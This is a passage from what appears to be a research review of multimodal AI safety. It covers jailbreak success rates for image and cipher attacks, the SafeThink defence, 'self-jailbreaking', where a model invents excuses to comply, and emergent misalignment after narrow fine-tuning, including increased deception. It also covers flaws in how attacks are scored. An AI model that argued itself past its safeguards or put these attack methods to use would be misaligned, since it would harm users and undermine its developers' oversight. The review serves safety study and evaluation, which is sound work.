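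They single out Mulberry-Llama as an exception whose safety improved, and suggest it could guide safer designs. Their scores support this only for plain requests. Under the picture attack, its average harm score was 3.4, compared with 2.5 for Llama 3.2 Vision, so a developer who copied its training might get a model that handles plain requests more safely but is easier to attack with pictures.

The loss of safety also varied greatly by topic. For requests about illegal activity, attack success rose from below 3% for Qwen2.5-VL to above 50% for R1-Onevision, which the paper reports as a nearly 25-fold increase. Ratios like this are largest where the base model was safest. On financial advice, Qwen2.5-VL already scored 4.0 out of 5 for plain requests, so it had little safety left to lose.

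### Safe reasoning that has become improbable

Ghosal and colleagues argue that reasoning training does not erase safe behaviour. On their account, safe continuations of a chain of thought still exist, but the model gives them a very low probability once it is under attack. In symbols, with z for the next reasoning step,

Pr[S(z) ≥ τ] ≈ 0

where S is the score from a separate safety model and τ the lowest acceptable score.

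To test this, researchers stopped three reasoning models partway through their responses to Hades attacks, had each model write up to 20 alternatives for the next step, and kept the one with the best safety score. Even that one stayed below the safety threshold. If each alternative had a 5% chance of being safe, a set of 20 would contain at least one safe step 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), so the chance must usually have been lower than 5%.

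This result shows that safe steps were rare, but a model with no safe behaviour left would have failed the test in the same way. The result also can't hold for every request, because R1-Onevision resisted about 31% of the attacks run by Ghosal and colleagues. Their standard was strict, since they sampled three full responses per request and counted the attack as successful if any response contained harm in its reasoning chain or answer.

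The evidence that safe behaviour survives comes from a defence called SafeThink. After each reasoning step, a safety classifier (Llama Guard 3) scores the reasoning so far from −1 to 1. If the score is 0 or higher, the model continues. If it is lower, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the model write new candidates. With this phrase, two candidates were enough to reach the threshold, while 20 had not been enough without it.

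On Hades, SafeThink cut R1-Onevision's attack success rate from 69.07% to 5.65%. Reminders in the first one to three reasoning steps were usually enough, probably because the early steps determine the direction of the rest. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures, barely changed, going from 65.20% to 65.00%. With a stricter threshold of 0.3, however, it fell to 61.4%, so the safety monitor can reduce accuracy even on maths. MathVista also doesn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, which the monitor is more likely to interrupt.

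### Was the safety retained or supplied?

Several facts suggest that R1-Onevision had retained some safety knowledge. SafeThink doesn't change the model's weights, and the three words it adds contain no information about which requests are harmful or why. The model wrote the refusals and the reasons for them itself.

But neutral phrases that only asked the model to reconsider, such as "Wait, think again", did not bring the reasoning above the threshold. The model needed to be told to consider safety. Even a model with no safety habits left could show much of the same effect by simply following that instruction.

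SafeThink's monitor, a classifier with its own safety training that detects when the reasoning has gone wrong, also contributed a good deal. Two defences that add a safety message without monitoring the reasoning lowered R1-Onevision's rate on Hades by at most about 25 points, compared with 63 for SafeThink. One of them starts every chain with "Let's think about safety first". In an example from the paper, a model began with those words and then explained how to hide malicious code in a file. Yousaf and colleagues likewise found that putting a safety instruction before a request was not enough to get good safety examples from multimodal reasoning models.

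The size of the improvement also suggests that at least part of it is new protection. R1-Onevision with SafeThink was much safer than Qwen2.5-VL without it (5.65% against 19.13%). If the reminder had only undone the effects of reasoning training, the rate should have ended near 19%.

The most reasonable reading is that the models kept the ability to refuse but lost the tendency to use it, and that SafeThink supplied the cue and determined when to give it. A useful control would apply SafeThink to a model trained to follow instructions but never trained for safety. If its attack success rate fell just as far, the case for retained safety would be much weaker. The results may also look slightly better than they would on new attacks, because Ghosal and colleagues chose the cue phrase using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks they used for testing.

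Making models skip the chain of thought was a poor safety fix. When Ghosal and colleagues did this with five reasoning models, average attack success on one benchmark fell only from 44.0% to 31.1%, and MathVista accuracy dropped by 9 points. Much of the weakness was therefore present before the models wrote any reasoning.

### Noticing the risk and answering anyway

Research on text-only models shows more directly which safety abilities survive reasoning training. Yong and Bach tested models that had learned to reason about maths, science or code. On 313 plainly harmful requests, attack success rates were below 5% for the base models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning versions, though the bar for counting a response as harmful was fairly low. Yet when asked whether the same requests were safe, the reasoning models labelled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

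Some of the chains show how a model gets from one to the other. When asked for ways to steal customers' credit card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model makes up the kind of excuse that an attacker would otherwise have to provide. Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of the successful requests, depending on the model. One of the affected models, s1.1, had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and typical self-jailbreaking phrases such as "maybe the user" did not appear in its training data.

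Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found the pattern in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. Their definition is broader than Yong and Bach's because it includes cases where the model noticed the danger, decided that a warning would be enough, and answered. These made up 57% of DeepSeek-R1's cases. Without them, its share falls to about 40%, which is within Yong and Bach's range. The two studies also used different requests, so this agreement may be partly luck, but most of the apparent conflict comes from whether answering with a warning counts as arguing past a risk.

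Yong and Bach's measurements of s1.1 suggest that the excuses are only part of the cause of its compliance. They computed a compliance direction in the activations, similar to a refusal direction with the sign reversed. At the last token of the request, before any reasoning, s1.1's activations were already far on the compliant side, while its base model's were far on the opposite side. During the reasoning, sentences with excuses lowered a second signal, for how harmful the request seemed, and raised compliance further. When Yong and Bach artificially restored the harmfulness signal after such a sentence, refusals came back, so the excuses seem to have some effect of their own.

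Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to s1.1's training produced a model that refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. So few examples could hardly teach a model from scratch what is harmful, so they more likely taught it to act on what it could already recognise. This fits the reading of SafeThink above. The evidence for all of this is weaker for models that accept images. The closest comes from Fang and colleagues, who found that harmful reasoning in three multimodal models usually led to a harmful answer. A safe answer followed in 12.4% of cases by one count and 16.9% by another.

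### Harmless fine-tuning of image generators

Image generators can drift in a similar way. Developers often try to make a model unable to draw certain things, such as nudity or violence, instead of teaching it to refuse. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (*SPQR*, 2025) applied eleven such methods to Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned the resulting models on harmless data and checked whether the forbidden content returned. They call whoever does the fine-tuning an unintentional attacker, for example a company adapting a model to a customer's style.

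Drift is the change in a harmfulness score h on a fixed set of harmful prompts:

Δ = h(after fine-tuning) − h(before)

and the robustness score is

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

By this formula, a model that does not change scores 0.5, and only a model that becomes safer can score higher. The published scores don't match the formula. One method, SalUn, left a harmfulness score of 0.2 out of 100, so it could improve by at most 0.2 and reach an R of at most 0.55, but the paper reports 1.000 for it in one test. Scores near 1 apparently mean little or no drift. They are safer to use for ranking the methods than for estimating how much harmful content came back.

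The methods RECE and AdvUnlearn both looked safe before full fine-tuning on ordinary captioned photographs. Afterward, on a safety scale from 0 to 1, RECE rose from 0.938 to 0.980, while AdvUnlearn fell from 0.894 to 0.159. Image quality improved for all eleven methods, and the pictures matched their prompts at least as well as before. A company that checked only image quality and prompt matching would therefore have missed AdvUnlearn's loss of safety.

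The type of harmless training data also mattered. ESD, another method, scored 0.684 after training on the ordinary photographs and 0.227 after training with Arabic prompts. Low-rank adaptation did less damage than full fine-tuning for most methods. A method called STEREO, for example, scored 0.923 with low-rank adaptation and 0.383 with full fine-tuning. But AdvUnlearn scored lower with low-rank adaptation (0.087) than with full fine-tuning (0.159), so a small update can still cause a large loss.

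## How narrow harmful fine-tuning spreads to unrelated behaviour

Ordinary training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from a single field can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions about other subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

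*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly. Fine-tuning must have caused the increase in misaligned behaviour, both the question and the harmful content must lie outside the training domain, and the change must be more than a loss of ability. A model that gives more bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice doesn't qualify.

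Unlike a jailbreak, emergent misalignment comes from the model's weights and needs no adversarial input. It also tends to appear as harmful answers to harmless questions, whereas a jailbreak gets the model to help with a harmful request. A test that only counts refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment completely. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The model gave misaligned answers to eight harmless questions, but a standard jailbreak benchmark showed no strong effect. Domingues and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B became more deceptive after fine-tuning on harmful text, although its refusal rate rose by 3.8 percentage points on average.

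### A small model trained on stereotypes about faces

Most of this research uses text alone. In the one exception covered here, Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. Two larger models wrote the questions and answers, and the photographs came from a public collection labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. In one example, the question is whether a teenager is already involved in street crime, and the harmful answer is a confident yes.

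They trained for one pass over 1,500 examples, using low-rank adaptation at six ranks from 8 to 256. The added matrices covered the vision encoder as well as the language model. They then tested each model on two sets of questions that were not about racial stereotypes: 150 typed prompts on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and 250 questions about everyday photographs.

The model answered each question three times, and an automated judge, GLM-4.6V, scored each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100. Gulati and Raval kept the highest of the three scores for each question, then averaged those scores over all the questions.

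| Model | Questions with images | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| Rank 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 |

The original model scored 1.37 on the questions with images. Raising the rank to 256 barely increased the score further, to 71.38. The effect appeared at every rank, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Keeping only the worst of three answers raises the scores considerably. If a model's answers score 90 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, the average answer scores 30, but the worst of three averages 90 × (1 − (2/3)³) ≈ 63. For the rank-128 model on questions with images, the score was 70.71 using the worst answer and 55.23 using the mean of all three. The mean is still very high, and averaging doesn't remove the pattern across ranks or the gap between images and text.

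The judge's instructions are a bigger concern because they require the judge to treat a wrong description of the picture as a sign of misalignment, and to choose the higher score range when unsure. Given one ordinary photograph, the rank-128 model described a skydiving scene that wasn't there, and the judge scored the answer 95 out of 100. The answer may have been offensive as well as wrong, but the score doesn't separate the two. Under the stricter definition, a model that has only become worse at describing pictures isn't emergently misaligned.

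Some of the remaining misalignment may also be partly a direct result of the training content rather than emergent. A model that makes a racial remark about someone in a holiday photograph is doing what it learned in training, even though the question is new. The published examples also include hostile remarks about a zebra, which are much stronger evidence of spread. Reporting the scores separately for photographs with and without people would help distinguish the two effects.

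Gulati and Raval report the same score, 39.12 ± 1.51, for rank 8 with only harmful data and for training data that was just 10% harmful. Two different models could get the same average, but the same average and margin of error, both to two decimal places, looks like a copying mistake. The appendix doesn't settle which of the two results is right, so neither is safe to rely on. The claim that 10% harmful data raised misalignment about 29-fold depends on this number, as does the size of the gap at rank 8, but the results at rank 128 don't.

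### Why a text-only test can miss the change

At rank 8, the fine-tuned model scored 1.19 on the text-only test, no higher than the original model scored on images, so a developer who ran only the text-only test would have seen nothing wrong.

Part of the explanation may be that a text-only question never passes through the vision encoder, so changes that fine-tuning made there can't affect the answer. Harmful behaviour that depends on those changes will appear only when the prompt includes an image.

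The model may also have learned to associate this behaviour with a particular kind of situation. Every training example contained a photograph, so a question about a new photograph resembles the training data more than a typed question does. Work on text suggests that this resemblance matters a lot. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran each original model on the prompts from the harmful training data and averaged its activations. They then measured how far the activations for 822 test prompts lay from that average, and fine-tuned the model. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmful answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning.

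The figure of −0.73 probably makes single prompts look more predictable than they are, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result for the layer that worked best. They also tested the importance of format more directly, by rewriting bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as requests for advice while keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets they tried.

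Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can depend even more sharply on context. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. On the usual test questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the model was told to format its answers as Python strings. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

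A fishing trip is not an adversarial input. These models still count as emergently misaligned, but they need a reminder of their training data to misbehave, so the contrast with a jailbreak is less clear than it first appears. A photograph could remind the model trained on faces of its training data in the same way. If so, tests should include inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data as well as unrelated subjects, and developers who fine-tune on pictures should test with pictures.

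These results don't show that images bring out misalignment more strongly in general, because the two test sets contain different questions. A model asked to describe a stranger in a photograph has more room to be insulting than one asked for a fact, and only answers about images can lose points for describing the picture wrongly. Replacing each photograph with a written caption would give a fairer comparison. Training a model on the same stereotypes in text alone would also help. If typed questions then produced the higher scores, the gap would come from similarity to the training data and have little to do with images themselves.

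### Do ten components contain the misalignment?

Gulati and Raval also looked for a simple internal pattern behind the harmful answers. They recorded the fine-tuned model's activations at the last token for a set of prompts that led to misaligned answers, and stacked them into a matrix with one row per prompt. Singular value decomposition breaks such a matrix into components, ordered by how much of the activations each accounts for. With σᵢ as the strength of component i, the share covered by the first k components is

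ρ(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

where r is here the total number of components. If the strengths are 6, 3, 2 and 1, the first component covers 36/50, or 72%. In the real model, the first ten covered 60% to 70%, out of as many as 2,560. Gulati and Raval conclude that the misalignment lies in a low-dimensional subspace, which would make it easier to monitor or remove.

However, the calculation doesn't isolate misalignment. It uses everything in the fine-tuned model's activations, including the subject of the question, the language and whatever all prompts have in common. Suppose two prompts have the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), and only the first leads to a hostile answer. The first component covers 99% of the total but describes only the 10 that they share. The other 1% contains the entire difference between the hostile and the harmless answer.

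A few components could dominate even in a model with no misalignment. Running the same calculation on the original model would show whether 60% to 70% is unusual. Applying it to the differences between the two models' activations would be better, although those differences would also include changes in style and accuracy.

Other work on text-only fine-tuning provides a stronger kind of evidence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-14B in which Soligo and colleagues found a misalignment direction, much as researchers find a refusal direction. Adding it to the original model made up to 50% of its responses misaligned, and removing it from the fine-tuned model eliminated the misalignment.

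Even a direction that passes this test may be specific to one set of training data. Li and colleagues studied a version of Olmo-3.1-32B that was trained on bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, whereas removing a direction taken from another copy of Olmo, trained on insecure code, raised it to 15.28%. A monitor based on one known case of emergent misalignment might therefore miss others, and a repair based on that case could make them worse.

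### Two partial remedies

Gulati and Raval tried to repair the rank-128 model in two ways. The first was further fine-tuning on about 2,000 safe examples from a narrow subject unrelated to the faces. They chose an unrelated subject because a developer might not know which data had caused the problem. The misalignment score on questions with images fell from 70.71 to 40.79.

They also tried steering, a direct change to the activations. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at one layer, then subtracted a multiple of it:

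h′ = h − α × mean(h_fine-tuned − h_original)

Here h is the activation, h′ is the corrected activation and α is the strength of the correction. The best score was 50.36, at layer 20 with α = 1.7. At layer 25, the score was 55.32 with α = 1.1 but rose to 69.09 with α = 1.7, probably because such a large correction made the answers less coherent. Steering in the opposite direction at layer 20 raised the score to 79.17.

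These changes in both directions are better evidence about the mechanism than the ten components, because they show that the average shift affects behaviour. Subtracting the average shift with α = 1 would cancel it at that layer, yet the score was still about 55 at α = 1.1. Much of the misalignment must therefore depend on something else, such as changes that vary between prompts or enter at later layers.

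Steering also only partly worked in a much larger text model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

Further training on safe data can look more effective than it is. In text experiments, Rao and colleagues alternated between training on risky and safe financial advice. At first, the misalignment collapsed after about 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid and lasting recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

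This July 2026 result casts doubt on how easily safe training repairs a model, but the initial misalignment still occurred. It is also a reason to check whether Gulati and Raval's safe examples differed from the stereotyped answers in length or style. If they did, part of the 42% reduction may have come from that difference.

A clean test result after such a repair isn't conclusive either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After that, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. With the instruction about Python strings, misaligned answers were about ten times as frequent, though still only 0.41% of answers. The repair had removed most of the misalignment, but slightly less than the usual test showed.

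### How robust is the effect?

Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with secure code as a comparison. Only two open models became consistently more misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The smallest model, with 4 billion, showed almost no effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Dickson's study of open models, which found misalignment well below 1%.

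The choice of training data makes a large difference, which may explain why the 4-billion-parameter Gemma did so badly after training on faces. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from insecure code to reckless medical advice, all 12 models became more misaligned. The researchers attribute this to medical advice being close to the test questions about harm and safety. Racial stereotypes are similarly close to what the faces experiment measures, since its judge's instructions list bias as a form of misalignment.

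Domingues and colleagues compared eight open models on 13 text datasets with the same training procedure. They measured eight kinds of behaviour and expressed each change as a share of the worst change still possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If 60% of a model's answers were deceptive before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, Δ would be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The last column of the table gives the change in average score on three ability tests, in percentage points.

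| Model | Average Δ | Δ for deception | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Model size explains little here, and the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 are practically tied. This doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because the size effect they found came mostly from models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the table has 70 billion. The design of Qwen3.8-27B may explain its near-zero result. Low-rank adaptation changed the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have affected it less.

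The choice of test questions also affects how common the problem seems. Many studies rely on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used. On those questions, fine-tuning on insecure code caused no misalignment, on average, in the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested. On their broader test, discriminatory answers increased, with a Δ of 0.18. Some models reported to resist emergent misalignment may therefore have been given tests that didn't cover the behaviour that changed.

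The last column of the table is the most worrying for the faces experiment. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points of ability on average, and its answers became less coherent. Domingues and colleagues used a learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update, of 0.00001. Gulati and Raval used 0.0002, 20 times as high. Learning rates aren't strictly comparable between different training set-ups, but the higher rate could plausibly have damaged the model's ability to describe pictures, and their judge would have counted that damage as misalignment.

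How thoroughly a model learns the harmful data also seems to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied Phi-4 and two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and found that lower error on the harmful training data generally went with worse behaviour elsewhere. They also tried many training schedules on risky financial advice, looking for one that taught the advice without the wider damage. On their largest set of test questions about harm, no run that learned the advice at least as well as another scored more than 1.5 points higher on alignment, out of 100.

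Misalignment may have risen with rank in the Gemma experiment because a higher rank lets the update fit the stereotypes more closely, and closer fitting could cause more spread at any rank. Comparing ranks at the same training error would separate the effect of rank from the effect of closer fitting.

Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about stopping early. In five of the seven training runs where insecure code caused misalignment, they could stop training before the misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90% of the new skill. This never worked with medical advice, because the misalignment developed along with the skill. The finding by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also comes from advice data, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Stereotypes about people are probably more like the advice than the code, so early stopping may not have helped Gemma much.

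How well aligned a fine-tuned model's answer is also depends on the question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could explain 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment across test questions from the activations those questions produced before the harmful training began. Some questions were already more likely than others to draw a bad answer. This fits Li and colleagues' finding about distance, and it means that an average score depends heavily on which questions the testers choose.

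Of the studies here, only Gulati and Raval's used images in training or testing. The others used only text, even with models such as Gemma 3 that accept pictures. The Gemma result therefore needs repeating with other vision-language models, and it needs a control. Gulati and Raval's dataset pairs each stereotyped answer with a safe answer to the same question about the same face, so researchers could train a second model on the safe answers with identical settings. If that model also scored well above 1.37 on everyday photographs, the excess would come from the training procedure or the judge, and only the rest of the 70.71 could be due to the stereotypes.

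## Why scores for the three classes cannot be compared directly

The model trained on stereotypes about faces had a misalignment score of 70.71, which is an average severity on a scale from 0 to 100. The visual cipher succeeded on 40.9% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5. Because one number measures severity and the other measures frequency, the higher number does not necessarily indicate a worse failure. An average severity of about 71 could mean that every question drew a fairly bad answer, or that about 71% of the questions drew the worst possible answer and the rest drew harmless ones.

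The table compares one test from each class.

| Class and test | What the score counts | Baseline | Judge | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal bypass: visual cipher | Requests that drew at least one fully compliant response | The same requests in a typed cipher | Majority of three language models | 5 |
| Reasoning distortion: disparity ratio | Accuracy lost on relation questions, divided by accuracy lost on object questions | The same questions with unaltered pictures | The benchmark's correct answers | 1 altered version of each picture |
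| Training drift: misalignment after training on faces | Severity of the answers, from 0 to 100 | The original model | One vision-language model | 3, keeping the worst |

The same behaviour can also move these scores in different directions. If a model misreads a picture, Azulay and colleagues count a failed attack, but Gulati and Raval told their judge to treat a wrong description as a sign of misalignment. A model that became worse at reading pictures could therefore look safer on the first test and less safe on the second, with no change in its willingness to do harm.

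Scores within a class can measure different things too. For reasoning distortion, Zhang, Wei and colleagues report the share of hijacked reasoning chains that their detector caught, while Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues count false answers that serve an attacker. A higher number is therefore better in the first case and worse in the second.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. The paper likens violating the first condition to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Comparisons between different classes of failure violate this condition, and comparisons between two jailbreak studies often do too.

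### How repeated attempts raise the score

If every attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The visual cipher worked on 15.1% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 with one try per request. If every request had that chance on every try, at least one of five tries would succeed for 1 − 0.849⁵ = 55.9% of requests, but Azulay and colleagues observed 40.9%. The table gives the same comparison, in percent, for other attacks in their study.

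| Attack and model | One try | Five tries, observed | Five tries, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cipher, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.1 | 40.9 | 55.9 |
| Text cipher, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 20.1 |
| Visual cipher, GPT-5.2 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 17.6 |
| FigStep, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 | 86.5 |
| FigStep, Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1 | 10.1 | 41.3 |

The prediction is too high in every row, most likely because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose the visual cipher works about 31% of the time on 48% of the requests and never on the other 52%. One try then succeeds on about 15% of all requests and five tries on about 41%, close to what Azulay and colleagues found. Other mixtures would also fit, and five tries aren't enough to distinguish a request that always fails from one that works once in a hundred attempts. But the results suggest that some requests always or almost always fail.

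*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found the same kind of variation across 159 HarmBench prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts. Averaged over all prompts, that chance falls much more slowly, often roughly as a power law, because a few prompts are very resistant. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the average follows a clean power law, so extrapolating from five attempts to a thousand would be unwise.

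The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. With one try, replacing words inside images worked on 3.6% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, and the text version worked on 6.1%. With five tries, the image version worked on 12.9% and the text version on 8.1%. The visual cipher's lead over the typed cipher on the same model also grew, from 10.7 percentage points with one try to 30.2 with five.

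Differences between papers can be much larger. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and another scored 31% with one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with a setting that made its responses highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

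*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. Against the text-only model Vicuna, a method that rewrites requests initially succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for a method based on nested fiction. After the researchers cut the rewriting method from five searches to one and gave the fiction method five responses instead of one, the rewriting method succeeded 16% of the time and the fiction method 66%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting how success varies across versions of the same attack, since a single rate depends on which version the testers chose.

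### Refusals, misunderstandings and harmless answers

Many studies search a response for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count the attack as successful if they find none. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, propose a scheme with two stages. The first sorts responses into refusals, responses that don't follow the instruction, and successful attacks:

P(refusal) + P(not following) + P(success) = 1

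The second stage rates how specific and useful the harmful response is on a five-point scale, which is then converted to a range from 0 to 1. Hard refusals are also separated from soft ones and from partial ones, where the model gives only some of what the user asked for.

The table shows the overall results, in percent, for four open models tested on four sets of attacks, with all types of refusal combined. The last column shows the success rate when everything except a refusal counts as a success.

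| Model | Refused | Did not follow | Successful attack | Everything except refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 20 | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36 | 15 | 48 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39 | 1 | 59 | 61 |
| InternVL2.5 | 42 | 1 | 57 | 58 |

Llama 3.2 Vision is the most vulnerable model by the last column and by far the least vulnerable by the one before it. Ren and colleagues say it often declined requests because it mistook them for attempts to identify someone. Some of its 76% could therefore be refusals made for the wrong reason, which would also lower its figure in the last column.

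Whether to count partial refusals as successes is another judgement call. They made up 19% of LLaVA-1.5's responses, and counting them would raise its success rate from 48% to 67%. The severity rating adds information that success rates lack. On one set of attacks, InternVL2.5 complied only 2% of the time, but those responses scored 0.90 for severity. LLaVA-1.5 complied 19% of the time, with an average severity of 0.71.

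A harmless answer can also count as a successful attack if the test requires a refusal. For example, when a benchmark question asked for a remedy for high blood pressure, LLaVA recommended lifestyle changes. When Ren and colleagues removed questions seeking professional advice, both success rates and severity scores fell. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a set of ten requests about political activities. They judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited complying with one request and clearly allowed complying with two, while the other seven were borderline.

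Tests that reward refusals have the opposite weakness. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on combinations of images and text, scoring safety, bias and unnecessary refusals separately. A model that refused everything would get full marks for safety and bias, and none on the harmless requests. Among the 16 models, better safety and bias scores often came with more unnecessary refusals. Liu and colleagues also rewrote each image and request as a single sentence and subtracted the model's score on that text from its score on the original pair. This helps separate difficulty with images from difficulty with the request itself, though the rewriting may make an implied danger more explicit.

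### How far to trust the judge

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to three text-only models. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests when judged by keyword matching, but on only 2.7% when judged by a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

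But no judge was always stricter. A classifier trained on human preferences gave the nested fiction method a success rate of zero, while the language model gave it 37.3%. Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independently labelled responses to check the judges against.

A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

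expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The first model scores 46% and the second 60%. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first model, and 0.9 and 0.3 for the second. The judge misses more successes from one model and raises more false alarms about the other.

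False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, a perfectly safe model would have a measured success rate of 5% with one attempt and 23% with five, assuming the errors are independent. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same unmodified requests 100 times each. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the language model judge for 50% of them, and a person reading the responses informally for about 42%.

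Small changes to an image can also raise the quality and safety scores it gets from judges that look at images, as Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*. The judges in the visual cipher study read only the intended task and the response, so an altered picture couldn't mislead them directly. But a judge that checks a description against an altered picture could make the same mistake as the model it is assessing.

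### Human ratings of two generations of models

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, relied on people instead. Experienced testers wrote 363 harmful prompts in two versions, one with an image and one with text alone. Ford and colleagues sent all 726 to four commercial models and later to a newer model from each company. Raters scored each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), and noted when a score of 1 was for a generic refusal. The two rounds produced 82,256 ratings.

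The table shows, in percent, the attack success rates from the paper's appendix and, to their right, the breakdown of ratings. The last four columns are based on the published counts.

| Model | Success, image | Success, text | Refusal | Harmless answer | Mild harm | Moderate harm or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 30 | 62.8 | 17.9 | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 26 | 0.4 | 73.0 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
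| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5 | 12 | 12.9 | 76.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 20 | 1.4 | 79.5 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
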